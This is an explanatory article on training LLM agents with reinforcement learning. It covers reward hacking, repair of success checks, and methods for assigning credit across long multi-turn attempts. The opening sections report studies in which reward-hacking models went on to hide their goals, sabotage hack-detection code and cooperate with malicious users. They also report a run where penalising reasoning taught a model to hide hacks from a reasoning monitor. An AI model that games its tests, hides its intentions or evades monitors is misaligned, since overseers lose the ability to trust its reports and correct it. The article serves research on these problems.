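A coding agent that games its tests produces bad code. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic researchers in November 2025, showed that the damage can extend far beyond the code. The researchers gave a pretrained model knowledge of possible hacks, either through extra training documents or through its instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments from Anthropic's production runs, chosen because they were vulnerable to those hacks. The hacks made the test software report success when the problem hadn't been solved.

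The model learned to hack the reward, as expected. At about the same point in training, its scores worsened on tests of quite different misbehaviour, which it had not been trained to do. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When asked a simple question about its goals, it reasoned about how to hide them in around half of its responses. When the researchers had it work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

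Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but the misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the hacking. The most surprising remedy was inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this setting. The model still hacked in more than 99% of attempts, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. A likely explanation is that the model doesn't learn to break rules in general when its instructions permit the hack.

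Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in supervised fine-tuning. They added requests for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, such as an instruction to write code that works only for the tests. In four settings, models learned less of that behaviour and lost little of the ability the training was meant to teach.

Anthropic's experiment shows that hacking can lead to wider misbehaviour, but not how often it does so in ordinary training, because the researchers supplied the hacks and picked the weak environments. The UK AI Security Institute's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026) also found some misbehaviour after hacking, at rates that varied between training set-ups. Developers seem to be reducing the hacking itself. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers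 a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

### Penalising the model's written reasoning

Models often write about a shortcut before taking it, so a developer might consider penalising such reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe one training run in which Google accidentally did this by applying a penalty meant for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well.

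The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61% during the run, but features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run without the exposed reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

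The model could score better under the penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them, and if it only stopped writing about them, it could still get the reward for passing. Anyone who judged this run by the model's reasoning alone would have seen a large improvement. Google cites the incident as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Leaving the reasoning alone helps keep it informative but doesn't guarantee it. In some of the UK AI Security Institute's set-ups, the model learned to hack while its reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss these cases.

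### Repairing the check

Developers can test a check before they train on it. Jiang and colleagues run each check on the starting state, where the conditions for required work must fail, and on the result of a reference solution, where every condition must hold. They then remove steps from the reference solution one at a time, and each condition for required work must fail at least once. Each condition that protects existing records must fail under some possible change.

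These tests expose conditions that are impossible to meet or that hold no matter what the agent does, but they don't expose missing conditions. The DeepChem tests ignore two of the four arrays, yet they would probably pass this inspection because they fail on the original code and pass on the developers' fix.

Some faults appear only when a capable agent tries the task. Jiang and colleagues had a stronger model attempt each task eight times. When every attempt failed, another agent looked for the cause, such as a missing tool or a check that required something not stated in the task. One round of repairs raised the share of solvable environments from 71.6% to 88.3%. Reinforcement learning with the resulting checks raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 37.6% to 40.3% on AutomationBench, a set of 600 business tasks. That gain reflects both the choice of environments and the quality of their checks.

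For code, a stricter standard is whether a project's maintainer would accept the change. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared this standard with ordinary tests in its 2025 study *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*. On 18 tasks from open-source projects, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests about 38% of the time, but none of its patches was ready to merge. Common faults included missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code. The model is old and the sample small, but the result shows that a test suite can leave out much of what a maintainer requires. Rewarding an agent for meeting the maintainer's standard would require a judge to assess most of it, and persuasive work can mislead a judge.

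With any check, developers can inspect a sample of rewarded attempts throughout training. If the check's errors are random, the share of rewards that are undeserved should fall as the agent improves. In the earlier example, it falls from 54% to 6% as the pass rate rises from 5% to 50%. If the share instead rises along with the reward, the agent is probably learning to exploit the check.

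## Why credit is hard to assign over many steps

Even a perfect success check shows only whether an attempt worked. In the following invented attempt at the DeepChem bug, the agent makes one mistake at turn 3 and then works well for 27 turns.

| Turn | Agent's output | Environment's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for `set_shard` | Two matches, one in the project's source code and one in an installed copy of the library |
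| 3 | Opens the installed copy and decides to work there | The code of `set_shard` |
| 9 | Writes and runs a script that repeats the user's steps | Ten rows, as the user reported |
| 22 | Edits `set_shard` so that it records the new shapes of both X and y | Confirmation of the edit |
| 27 | Reruns the script, printing both shapes | Nine rows for each |
| 30 | Submits | End of session |

The hidden test runs the source code, which the agent never changed, so the reward is 0. The edit at turn 22 would have passed the test if the agent had made it in the right file.

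### One number for every turn

If two of eight attempts at this task pass, GRPO gives each failed attempt an advantage of −0.58 and applies it to every token the agent wrote. Training therefore makes both the mistake at turn 3 and the correct edit at turn 22 less likely.

Suppose the agent normally passes this task 25% of the time. In half of its attempts, it chooses the installed copy at turn 3 and then passes only 5% of the time. In the other half, it chooses the source code and passes 45% of the time. When an attempt with the installed copy fails, accurate credit would be −0.20 for turn 3, because that mistake lowered the chance of success from 25% to 5%, and −0.05 in total for the later turns and any luck in the environment's responses. But subtracting the group's average from the failed attempt's reward gives −0.25 to each of the 30 turns.

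*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem partly to the baseline. The baseline is the group's average reward, which estimates the chance of success at the start of the task, but that chance changes as the agent works. If an agent has reached a 90% chance of success by turn 25 and then passes, its last few turns together added at most 0.10 to that chance. With a baseline of 0.25, each of those turns still gets a credit of +0.75.

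Uniform credit is still correct on average. After the mistake at turn 3, training pushes down almost everything the agent does, good or bad. Over many attempts that reach the same point, these pushes cancel out, because the probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to 1. But Bjarnason and colleagues found that attempts at the same task diverge within the first few percent of their tokens, so an agent almost never reaches exactly the same point twice. The pushes can therefore cancel only across situations that the network represents similarly.

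### Longer attempts and noisier updates

Attempts have become much longer. In *SWE-agent* (2024), GPT-4 took about 15 turns on average for the SWE-bench tasks it solved, and three quarters of those attempts ended within 18 turns. Zhang's survey of credit assignment cites a later SWE-bench set-up with an average of about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, and gives these typical ranges:

| Environment | Turns | Tokens |
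|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) and WebShop (online shopping) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| WebArena (tasks on several kinds of website) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| SWE-bench (software repair) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
| OSWorld (tasks on a desktop computer) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

Training can lengthen attempts further. Golubev and colleagues' agent took significantly more steps per attempt during the second stage of its training, when it worked on harder tasks. Longer attempts also fail more often. In *SWE-Master*, the two models that supplied demonstrations solved most of their tasks in 20 to 60 turns, and their success rate fell steadily as the number of turns rose. Some of that fall occurs because harder tasks take more turns.

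Extra turns add noise to the training signal. Suppose an agent takes 30 turns and picks between two options with equal probability at each one, but only the choice at turn 3 affects the result. The agent succeeds half the time, so with a baseline of 0.5 the advantage is +0.5 or −0.5. The policy gradient multiplies this by one minus the probability of the option taken, so each turn receives a push of size 0.25. The push at turn 3 always favours the right option, because success reinforces that option and failure discourages the wrong one, but at each of the other 29 turns the direction is random.

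Independent random pushes combine like the steps of a random walk, so the 29 useless ones have a combined size of about √29 × 0.25, or 1.35, more than five times the useful push. Averaging over N attempts shrinks this noise by a factor of √N, so it takes 29 attempts to reduce it to the size of the useful push, and 99 attempts if the task has 100 turns.

The noise shrinks if the agent is already sure of what to do at the irrelevant turns. If it picks one option 99% of the time at each of these turns, their combined noise in a single attempt is only about 0.27, close to the size of the useful push. So the noise depends on how many uncertain choices an attempt contains, which can be few even when the attempt has many turns. Zhang likewise rejects any universal formula based on length alone, because the variance also depends on the baseline and on how the gradients of different actions vary together.

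Noisy credit may change how agents behave as well as slow their learning. Zhang cites RAGEN, a 2025 framework for training agents. Its developers report that agents rewarded only at the end of a task settled into repeating the same safe actions, which they call an "echo trap". Zhang treats this as evidence that the failure can happen, not that it always does.

Small effects are the hardest to detect. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out that a learner that sees only outcomes can test whether a step was correct only through a difference in how often attempts succeed. Suppose half of the attempts include a certain action. If attempts with the action pass 75% of the time and those without it pass 25% of the time, about a dozen attempts in total are enough for the difference to be twice its standard error. If the rates are 52% and 50%, it takes about 10,000.

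### At most one bit per attempt

A result of pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question, and it carries that much only when both answers are equally likely. With a pass rate of p, the average is

information per attempt = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When the probability of success is 0.01, the outcome of an attempt carries about 0.08 bits of information on average. A success carries 6.6 bits because it is rare, but 99 in 100 attempts fail, and each failure carries only 0.014 bits.

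Identifying the one wrong turn among 64 requires six bits of information. If each attempt provides 0.08 bits, even an ideal method would need about 75 attempts. At 131,000 tokens per attempt, that is nearly ten million tokens.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* uses this argument to predict how many parameters reinforcement learning needs to change. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which provides at most 320,000 bits. LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, has about 3 million trainable parameters in this model at its smallest setting. As predicted, it performed as well as training all 8 billion parameters. By the same count, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero received at most 5.3 million bits from its 5.3 million training attempts.

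The experiment fits the argument but does not prove it, since a small adapter might suffice for other reasons. It also used only single-answer mathematics problems, which are much shorter than an agent's tasks.

Reinforcement learning often improves a model within ten updates, even though outcomes carry so little information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues that the relevance of the information matters more than its amount. Most of what a model learns by predicting text has nothing to do with completing a given task, whereas an outcome reward measures task success directly, so a few relevant bits can be enough to improve a model that already has most of the necessary skills.

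As support, the essay cites evidence that reinforcement learning works better than repeated fine-tuning on a model's own successful attempts, even though fine-tuning computes a loss on every token. This comparison gives less support than it seems to, because the model wrote those tokens itself and the only new information is that the attempt passed. Fine-tuning on fresh successes follows the gradient of log p, where p is the probability of success, so any advantage of reinforcement learning must come from something else, such as its use of failed attempts. The essay's other conclusion, that the method needs a starting model that already succeeds sometimes, is easier to defend.

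### Groups in which every attempt fails

Long tasks make successes rare early in training. An agent that makes each of 30 necessary decisions correctly 86% of the time, independently, completes the whole task only about 1% of the time. Its average attempt contains about 26 correct decisions, but nearly every attempt receives a reward of 0.

Groups without a success teach the agent nothing, and a group of N attempts contains no success with probability (1 − p)^N:

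| Pass rate | All 8 attempts fail | All 64 attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 4% |
| 25% | 10% | Almost never |

At a pass rate of 1%, a developer must run about 13 groups of eight attempts, on average, to get a group that contains a success. At 131,000 tokens per attempt, that is nearly 14 million tokens. Larger groups are more likely to contain a success, but they need just as many attempts per success on average, because the pass rate is still 1%.

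### What one action contributed

"Turn 3 was the mistake" is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, so it needs a stated alternative. Zhang defines an action's contribution as a difference in expected outcomes. Let z be the full state just before the action, including everything the agent can't see. For an action a and an alternative a′,

contribution of a = E[R | take a in state z] − E[R | take a′ in state z]

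Both expectations assume the same policy for the remaining turns and the same success check.

How much a mistake contributed depends on what it is compared with and which policy continues the attempt, so more than one value can be correct. Opening the installed copy, the mistake here, gives a 5% chance of success, and opening the source code gives 45%. The mistake therefore contributed −0.40 compared with opening the source code. It contributed −0.20 compared with the agent's usual mix of choices, which is its advantage. A stronger agent might notice before submitting that the source code was unchanged. If it then passed 60% of the time after the mistake and 70% without it, the contribution would be only −0.10.

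Zhang proves that a developer can measure this contribution by restoring the state. For the DeepChem task, the developer could save a snapshot of the whole machine after turn 2, run both versions of turn 3 from it, and let the same policy finish each one many times. The average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the contribution.

Giving the agent the same text again is not enough, because files, running programs or a website may have changed. Zhang also recommends repeating the same action from the same snapshot to see how much the results vary.

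### When a log does not show whether an action helped

Without a restored state, a record of past attempts may not even show whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with an example built on a hidden coin flip. In a concrete version, an agent sees a status message before deciding whether to restart a service, but the log omits the message. The service is busy half the time and idle the other half. The agent restarts it whenever it is busy and never when it is idle, and every attempt succeeds.

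The log shows restarts in half the attempts, no restart in the other half, and a reward of 1 every time. Two different worlds could produce this log:

| Hidden status | What the agent did | Reward | Reward for the opposite choice in world A | Reward for the opposite choice in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | Restarted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Idle | Left it alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world A, an agent that always restarts would succeed every time, and one that never restarts would succeed half the time, so restarting raises the success rate by 50 percentage points on average. In world B, the rates are swapped, so restarting lowers the success rate by the same amount. The two worlds produce identical logs, so analyzing the logs can't distinguish them, however many attempts are recorded. Restoring the saved states and trying the opposite choice would show which world the agent is in.

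The example depends on the agent having acted on information missing from the log. A language model chooses its output from the text in its context, plus random sampling, so a complete record of that context removes this problem. The log could then be used to estimate an action's average effect over the hidden states if both actions occurred often enough after the same history, but histories rarely repeat in long tasks. Logs are also often incomplete. They may omit the model's reasoning, an image or the results of a summarised conversation, or they may record the actions of a human expert who could see more than the log shows.

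Zhang had two researchers classify 42 papers on credit assignment, and only 10 of the papers proposed a mechanism that explicitly deals with partial observability. The researchers initially disagreed on nine papers, so the category requires judgement.

### Does feedback on each step make learning easier?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask how many more attempts a learner needs if it sees only the total reward instead of the reward at each step. In their setting, the total is the sum of the step rewards, and the learner works from a fixed set of recorded attempts. They fit a function that assigns a reward to each step so that the sums match the recorded totals. They then use these estimates in place of the missing step rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting error in a policy's estimated total reward satisfies

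error ≤ constant × T^(3/2) × √(C · log(K/δ) / n)

T is the number of steps, n is the number of attempts, and K is the number of reward functions considered. C measures coverage as the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the policy visits a pair to how often the recorded attempts do.

The result is encouraging because C compares single steps rather than whole trajectories. Suppose a task has 30 steps with two options at each, and the state records only the step number. If the recorded attempts chose at random and the new policy always picks the first option, the new policy takes each of its actions twice as often as the recorded attempts did, so C is 2. But it produces its one trajectory 2³⁰ (about a billion) times as often. Earlier analyses of learning from totals depended on this trajectory ratio.

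If a fitted reward gives the right total for every attempt, its errors on individual steps don't affect the choice between routes to the same state. Suppose it overvalues one route to a state by 0.2. To match the totals, it must undervalue every continuation from that state by 0.2. Other attempts reach the same state by another route, and their totals are right only if it overvalues that route by 0.2 too. The error is therefore the same for both routes.

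This reasoning works only if different attempts pass through the same states. If the state is all the text so far, as it usually is for a language model, two attempts that diverge never share a state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C then essentially compares whole trajectories, so in the 30-step example it would again be about a billion. Their guarantee can help a language-model agent only if a much shorter description of the situation, such as the current contents of the files, is enough to predict what follows.

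Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that collects its own attempts. With good coverage, their algorithm needs at most about T times as many attempts as a comparable one that sees step rewards. But they show that fitting step rewards first and then acting on them can leave an agent stuck. In their example, the first step always earns the same reward, and the agent chooses between two options at the second:

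| | Step 1 | Option A | Option B | Total with A | Total with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Mistaken estimate | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

An agent that adopts the mistaken estimate chooses B and receives 0.39, exactly as the estimate predicted. It never tries A, so it never discovers the mistake. Chen and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by choosing the reward estimate and the plan together and favouring combinations that predict a high total reward, which gives the agent a reason to try A.

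They also prove that learning from outcomes alone can take exponentially more attempts than learning from step rewards, even with only two steps. The agent picks one of many directions in a d-dimensional space, one of which is secretly the best. The first step's reward rises as the choice gets closer to the secret direction, and the second step's reward falls by the same amount. The total is therefore the same for every direction except the secret one, which earns a small bonus. With step rewards, the agent learns whether it is getting closer, and the number of attempts it needs grows roughly with d². With only totals, it has to try one direction after another, and the number of attempts grows exponentially with d. In 100 dimensions, the proof allows for more than 600 million directions.

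This does not contradict the positive results, because no set of attempts can cover so many directions well. The example is artificial, but success checks can hide progress in a similar way. On the DeepChem bug, a patch that fixes X but not y receives the same reward of 0 as no patch.

Neither paper settles how useful it would be to tell an agent which of its turns were mistakes, because the step rewards in both are parts of the total reward. When the only reward comes from a hidden test at the end, the true reward for every earlier step is 0, and revealing those zeros would not help the agent. It would help the agent to learn that turn 3 cut its chance of success from 25% to 5%, but someone would first have to estimate both probabilities.

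## Methods for assigning credit to single steps

In the failed DeepChem attempt, turn 3 cut the chance of success from 25% to 5%. Developers could give the turn exact credit if they knew those two probabilities. They don't, so credit-assignment methods either estimate such probabilities or use a substitute that is easier to compute. Most methods keep the outcome reward and change only the advantage, so that turns in the same attempt can get different values.

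### Learned estimates of the chance of success

One approach uses a critic, a network that predicts the reward, as in PPO. The critic's prediction after history h is V(h), and the credit for a turn is the change in V across that turn. A perfect critic would give turn 3 a credit of −0.20. It would give roughly zero to the turns between turn 3 and the last, because the chance of success stays at 5%. The last turn would get −0.05, because the actual reward of 0 replaces the prediction of 0.05.

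Real predictions are noisy, so PPO usually adds in later changes with shrinking weights, a formula known as generalised advantage estimation (GAE). If δ_t is the change at turn t,

credit for turn t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

With λ = 0, a turn's credit is only the immediate change in V. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, so the credit is the final reward minus V just before the turn, which is −0.25 for turn 3 and −0.05 for each later turn. A small λ makes the credit depend heavily on the critic's accuracy, while a large λ makes it depend more on chance in later turns.

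ArCHer, an early method of this kind from 2024, works at two levels, according to Zhang's survey. A critic learns the value of each complete turn from stored past attempts by moving each prediction towards the next one (temporal-difference learning). The policy then trains token by token, with the critic's value for the turn as its reward. Reusing past attempts reduces the need for new interaction with the environment. In its developers' multi-turn experiments, ArCHer learned effective behaviour where PPO with a single reward per attempt did not.

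A step-level reward model, or process reward model, scores each step. Math-Shepherd, a method for mathematics, samples several continuations from each step of a solution, labels the step by how many reach the right answer, and trains a model to predict the labels. For an agent, every continuation requires running the environment again, so AgentPRM (2025) uses temporal-difference learning and generalized advantage estimation (GAE) instead. AgentPRM reports eight times better sample efficiency than with sampled labels, on tasks that include tool use and web navigation. However, temporal-difference learning trains the model partly on its own predictions, so the model inherits their errors.

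Step scores also give the agent something new to exploit. If training adds up the scores, an agent can collect many safe, well-scored steps that don't help. PURE, another method for mathematics, values a step by the worst score still to come, so good steps can't make up for a bad one. SWEET-RL (2025) addresses a different weakness by giving the critic information that the agent lacks, such as the reference answer and the rest of the attempt. A critic given the developers' fix could mark down turn 3 at once.

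Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested how well an ordinary PPO critic ranks actions. They sampled several actions from a single point in an attempt and, after each action, continued the attempt to the end several times. They then checked whether the critic ranked pairs of actions in the same order as the measured rewards did. On ALFWorld and WebShop, the critic's accuracy fell with distance from the end of the attempt and was close to chance for the most distant third of decisions.

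Their own method, SCALE, published in October 2026, gives the critic a second output, P(h), which predicts the probability of success. SCALE applies the GAE formula to changes in P and adds the result to PPO's usual advantage:

advantage = usual advantage + β · c · success credit

β is a constant, and c measures how reliable P currently is. It is the product of two scores between 0 and 1. One is the reduction in squared error compared with always predicting the batch's average success rate, and the other is the share of the variation in outcomes that P explains. When P is right on average, the two scores are equal. A critic that removes 40% of the squared error therefore gets a weight of only 0.16.

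With Qwen2.5-7B, SCALE completed 83.8% of WebShop tasks, compared with 79.7% for the best competing method and 68.7% for PPO. Its lead over the best competing method was smaller on ALFWorld, at 2.9 points. Each training iteration takes about as long as with GRPO. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B with parts of the method removed, using BFCL-v4, a function-calling benchmark, and AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Scores are averages over four attempts per task.

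| | BFCL-v4 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 36.25% | 26.68% |
| SCALE without the success output | 43.25% | 39.91% |
| SCALE without success credit | 46.25% | 43.97% |
| SCALE with immediate changes in P only | 39.75% | 31.14% |
| Full SCALE | 51.75% | 49.12% |

About half of SCALE's lead over PPO remains when the success output is removed, so something else in the set-up must account for that half. Crediting each action with only the immediate change in P worked worse than using no success credit.

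### Comparing actions taken from the same state

A critic has to generalise from one history to another. GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimisation, 2025) instead looks for moments when several attempts at a task were in the same situation. It groups all turns that began with exactly the same observation, and gives each turn the reward its attempt went on to earn, with a discount for later rewards. Then it subtracts the group's average and, in some settings, divides by the standard deviation. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which builds on GiGPO, gives the combined signal as

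advantage = trajectory-level credit + ω · local credit

where the trajectory-level credit is GRPO's and ω is a constant.

Suppose eight attempts at the DeepChem bug begin with the same search and get the same two matches. Four open the source code, and two of those pass. The other four open the installed copy and fail. Without the discount and the division, the local credit is:

| Observation before the turn | Attempts | Passes | Local credit if the attempt passes | Local credit if it fails |
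|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two search matches | 8 | 2 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Source code of `set_shard` | 4 | 2 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Installed copy of `set_shard` | 4 | 0 | None pass | 0 |

On average, opening the source code receives +0.25 and opening the installed copy receives −0.25. The next action after opening the installed copy receives no local penalty, because no attempt succeeded from there, but the trajectory-level credit still gives it −0.25. With ω = 1, the corresponding action in a failed attempt on the source code receives −0.75, because other attempts succeeded from that point.

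GiGPO needs no extra model or attempts. Qwen2.5-1.5B trained with GiGPO reached a success rate of 86.7% on ALFWorld, compared with 72.8% under GRPO, and 67.4% on WebShop, compared with 56.8%.

The method depends on exact repeats of a state. Household simulations and shopping sites produce many of them, but two coding attempts that print slightly different output never form a group, and a turn that is alone in its group has nothing to be compared with. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* that states also recur less often as an agent nears the end of a long task. Identical observations can also follow different histories. For example, an agent that has fixed a bug and one that has changed nothing may both see the same list of files.

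### Branching from intermediate states

Developers can also run several attempts from the same point. VinePPO (2025), designed for mathematics, cuts an answer off at many points, samples K continuations from each, and uses the share that reach the right answer as the estimated chance of success from that point. It needs no critic, and its estimates are right on average for the policy that generates the continuations. In the reported experiments, it outperformed PPO on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH.

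Estimating the probability of success at each turn by sampling continuations would take far more compute for an agent. Four continuations from each of 30 turns make 120 partial attempts, equivalent to about 60 full ones, since a continuation covers half the attempt on average. The estimates would still be rough. If the true probability of success is 25% before turn 3 and 5% after it, four continuations at each point estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.24, which is larger than the true difference of 0.20. Reducing the standard error to 0.10 takes about 24 continuations at each point.

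The environment must also return to its saved state each time. Even with text alone, feeding the same words back into a model doesn't exactly reproduce the original computation. Zhang cites Matteson (2026), which shows that this difference can add noise to the credit for single tokens.

Tree methods generate fewer turns by letting attempts share their early ones. TEMPO, a method for mathematics, splits an answer at decision points and passes the average result of the finished branches back up the tree. AT²PO (2026) uses a tree search to derive an advantage for each of an agent's turns. Four 30-turn attempts that share their first 15 turns take 75 turns instead of 120. But those four results can't show whether different choices in the shared turns would have done better, so branching later saves more turns but gives less information about early mistakes. Zhang lists AT²PO among the newest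 methods, which the survey's audit of reporting doesn't cover.

### Scoring actions once the outcome is known

Hindsight methods avoid new attempts altogether. They rely on Bayes' rule, applied at a fixed point in the attempt:

P(success | action) = P(success) × P(action | success) / P(action)

In the DeepChem example, the agent opens the source code in half of all its attempts and in 90% of its successful ones. The ratio is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Multiplying this by the overall 25% chance of success gives 45%, which is the agent's actual chance of success after opening the source code. For the installed copy, the ratio is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, which gives 5%.

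HCAPO, proposed by Tan and colleagues, uses the language model itself to approximate P(action | success). After an attempt ends, the training software adds the final state to the prompt and computes the probability the model now assigns to each action it took. An action's score is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. HCAPO divides this score by the attempt's average, multiplies it by the discounted reward, compares the product with the rest of the group, and adds the result to GRPO's advantage. It discards negative corrections in successful attempts. This step takes about 8.3% of training time because the model only scores existing text.

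With Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld, HCAPO reached a success rate of 91.4%, compared with 77.6% for GRPO and 90.8% for GiGPO. Sharing credit between neighbouring turns raised HCAPO's rate to 96.9%. On WebShop, the HCAPO-trained agent took about 5.8 steps per attempt, compared with 7.8 under GRPO.

HCAPO's shortcut is to divide by the attempt's average score and not by the action's original probability, as Bayes' rule requires. Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026) correct this in *RELACE* by scoring each action both with and without knowledge of the outcome. Take an invented attempt with two actions:

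| Action | Probability at the time | Probability in hindsight | HCAPO's weight | RELACE's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Unexpected | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

Knowing the outcome made the unexpected action four times as probable and left the routine one's probability unchanged, but HCAPO gives the routine action more weight because it was already probable. RELACE divides each action's probability given the outcome by its probability without that knowledge, before normalising the ratios within the attempt. It multiplies the rewards by these weights and then compares turns with the same observation, as GiGPO does. On WebShop with Qwen2.5-1.5B, RELACE reached 79.4%, compared with 73.8% for GiGPO. Replacing the ratio with the hindsight score alone gave 75.8%.

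Neither method can find the mistake in a failed attempt. Both multiply each step's weight by the attempt's reward, so if the reward is 0, every step gets zero credit. They can only redistribute credit within successful attempts. The hindsight probabilities are also the model's own estimates, which may be wrong. If those estimates link tidy code to success, tidy code will get credit whether or not it helped.

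### Credit for reaching milestones

Wang and colleagues' BEACON method extracts information from failed attempts. It requires a program that detects milestones, such as picking up or heating an object in ALFWorld. An action that leads to a milestone t steps later receives the milestone reward times 0.95^t, so an action ten steps earlier receives about 60% of it. Actions after the last milestone receive no milestone reward. BEACON compares each action's reward with the average among attempts that reached the same milestone, then adds GRPO's trajectory-level advantage to the result.

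Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two ALFWorld attempts, one that reached two milestones and then failed, and another that succeeded despite an unnecessary detour.

| | GRPO | GiGPO | BEACON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone in the failed attempt | −2.50 | −4.00 | +0.51 |
| Detour in the successful attempt | +7.50 | +8.10 | −1.10 |

GRPO's two figures fit a reward of 10 for success, a group in which a quarter of the attempts succeed, and no division by the standard deviation. GiGPO gives the milestone the lowest value in the failed attempt because it compares that attempt with others that passed through the same state and went on to succeed. This low value is mostly noise, since the same action gets positive credit in those other attempts. Wang and colleagues found that under GRPO, at the peak, over 40% of the actions that recurred in the same state had a positive advantage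 in one attempt and a negative one in another.

With Qwen2.5-1.5B, BEACON reached 91.4% on ALFWorld, compared with 72.8% for GRPO and 86.1% for GiGPO. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated experiments in which the environment itself reports subgoals, it reached 45.3%, compared with 21.1% for GRPO and 25.8% for GiGPO. The ALFWorld score fell to 74.2% when the researchers placed milestones at random, and to 82.8% when they hid half of the real ones. BEACON adds little computation, but someone has to write the milestone detector for each kind of task.

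A developer could reward a coding agent for reaching milestones, such as reproducing the error. But the developer has to judge which intermediate steps count as progress, and will reward the agent for the wrong ones if that judgement is mistaken.

### Using likelihood to direct the credit

GACA (granularity-adaptive credit assignment) keeps GiGPO's trajectory-level and local credit and changes the mixture from turn to turn. It takes the average negative log-probability of the tokens in a turn, which measures how surprising the turn was to the model that wrote it, and divides it by the average for the attempt. Call the result s. The local credit then gets the weight

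w = min(0.5 + 0.25s, 1)

advantage = (1 − w) · trajectory-level credit + w · local credit

A turn of average surprise has a local weight of 0.75, and one at least twice as surprising has a weight of 1. More surprising turns get more local weight because the agent probably had real alternatives, so its choice matters more. In the GiGPO example, the first action after opening the installed copy has a trajectory-level credit of −0.25 and a local credit of 0, so at average surprise its total credit is −0.06.

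Task success determines the rewards, and likelihood only affects how training spreads them over the turns. Unlike a plausibility reward, this method does not reward a turn for being probable. If every attempt in a group gets the same reward, both kinds of credit are essentially zero, so the mixture makes no difference.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* compares several mixtures on ALFWorld, all with Qwen2.5-1.5B and the same training procedure:

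| Mixture | Success |
|---|---|
| Trajectory-level credit only | 85.94% |
| Local credit only | 84.60% |
| Half of each at every turn | 93.05% |
| GACA's weights, shuffled among the turns of an attempt | 88.54% |
| GACA | 96.88% |

Most of the improvement comes from combining the two kinds of credit. Using surprise to set the mixture adds 3.8 points over the best fixed mixture, and the result with shuffled weights suggests that it matters which turns get which weight. CARL (2025) uses a similar cue to save computation. It updates the policy only at turns where the model was uncertain, and it matched full training with 72% fewer gradient updates.

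Surprise can still be a misleading guide to which steps matter. If an agent mistakenly assigns a high probability to opening the installed copy of a file, GACA will score that step as unsurprising, even though it is the agent's worst decision. The measure also covers the agent's written reasoning, so an unusual choice of words can count as much as an unusual action.

### Equal compute and equal baselines

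An agent might do just as well if developers used the compute for step-level credit to run more attempts with uniform credit instead. Some methods add too little compute for this to explain their gains. GACA's calculations take 0.09 seconds of a 372-second iteration, and an extra 8% of attempts is unlikely to lift GRPO by the 14 points that separate it from HCAPO on ALFWorld. With branching, the extra compute could explain the gains, because scoring one 30-turn attempt with four continuations per turn takes as much compute as 60 more attempts. Zhang found no paper that systematically compares the two uses of compute, and conjectures that finer credit becomes the better use as attempts get longer.

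Differences in training length are harder to correct for. GACA's 96.88% comes from update 275 of a single run. The researchers evaluated the model every five updates for 300 updates and reported the best result, which tends to favour a lucky one. At update 150, when BEACON's training ended, GACA had reached 92.2%, compared with BEACON's 91.4%.

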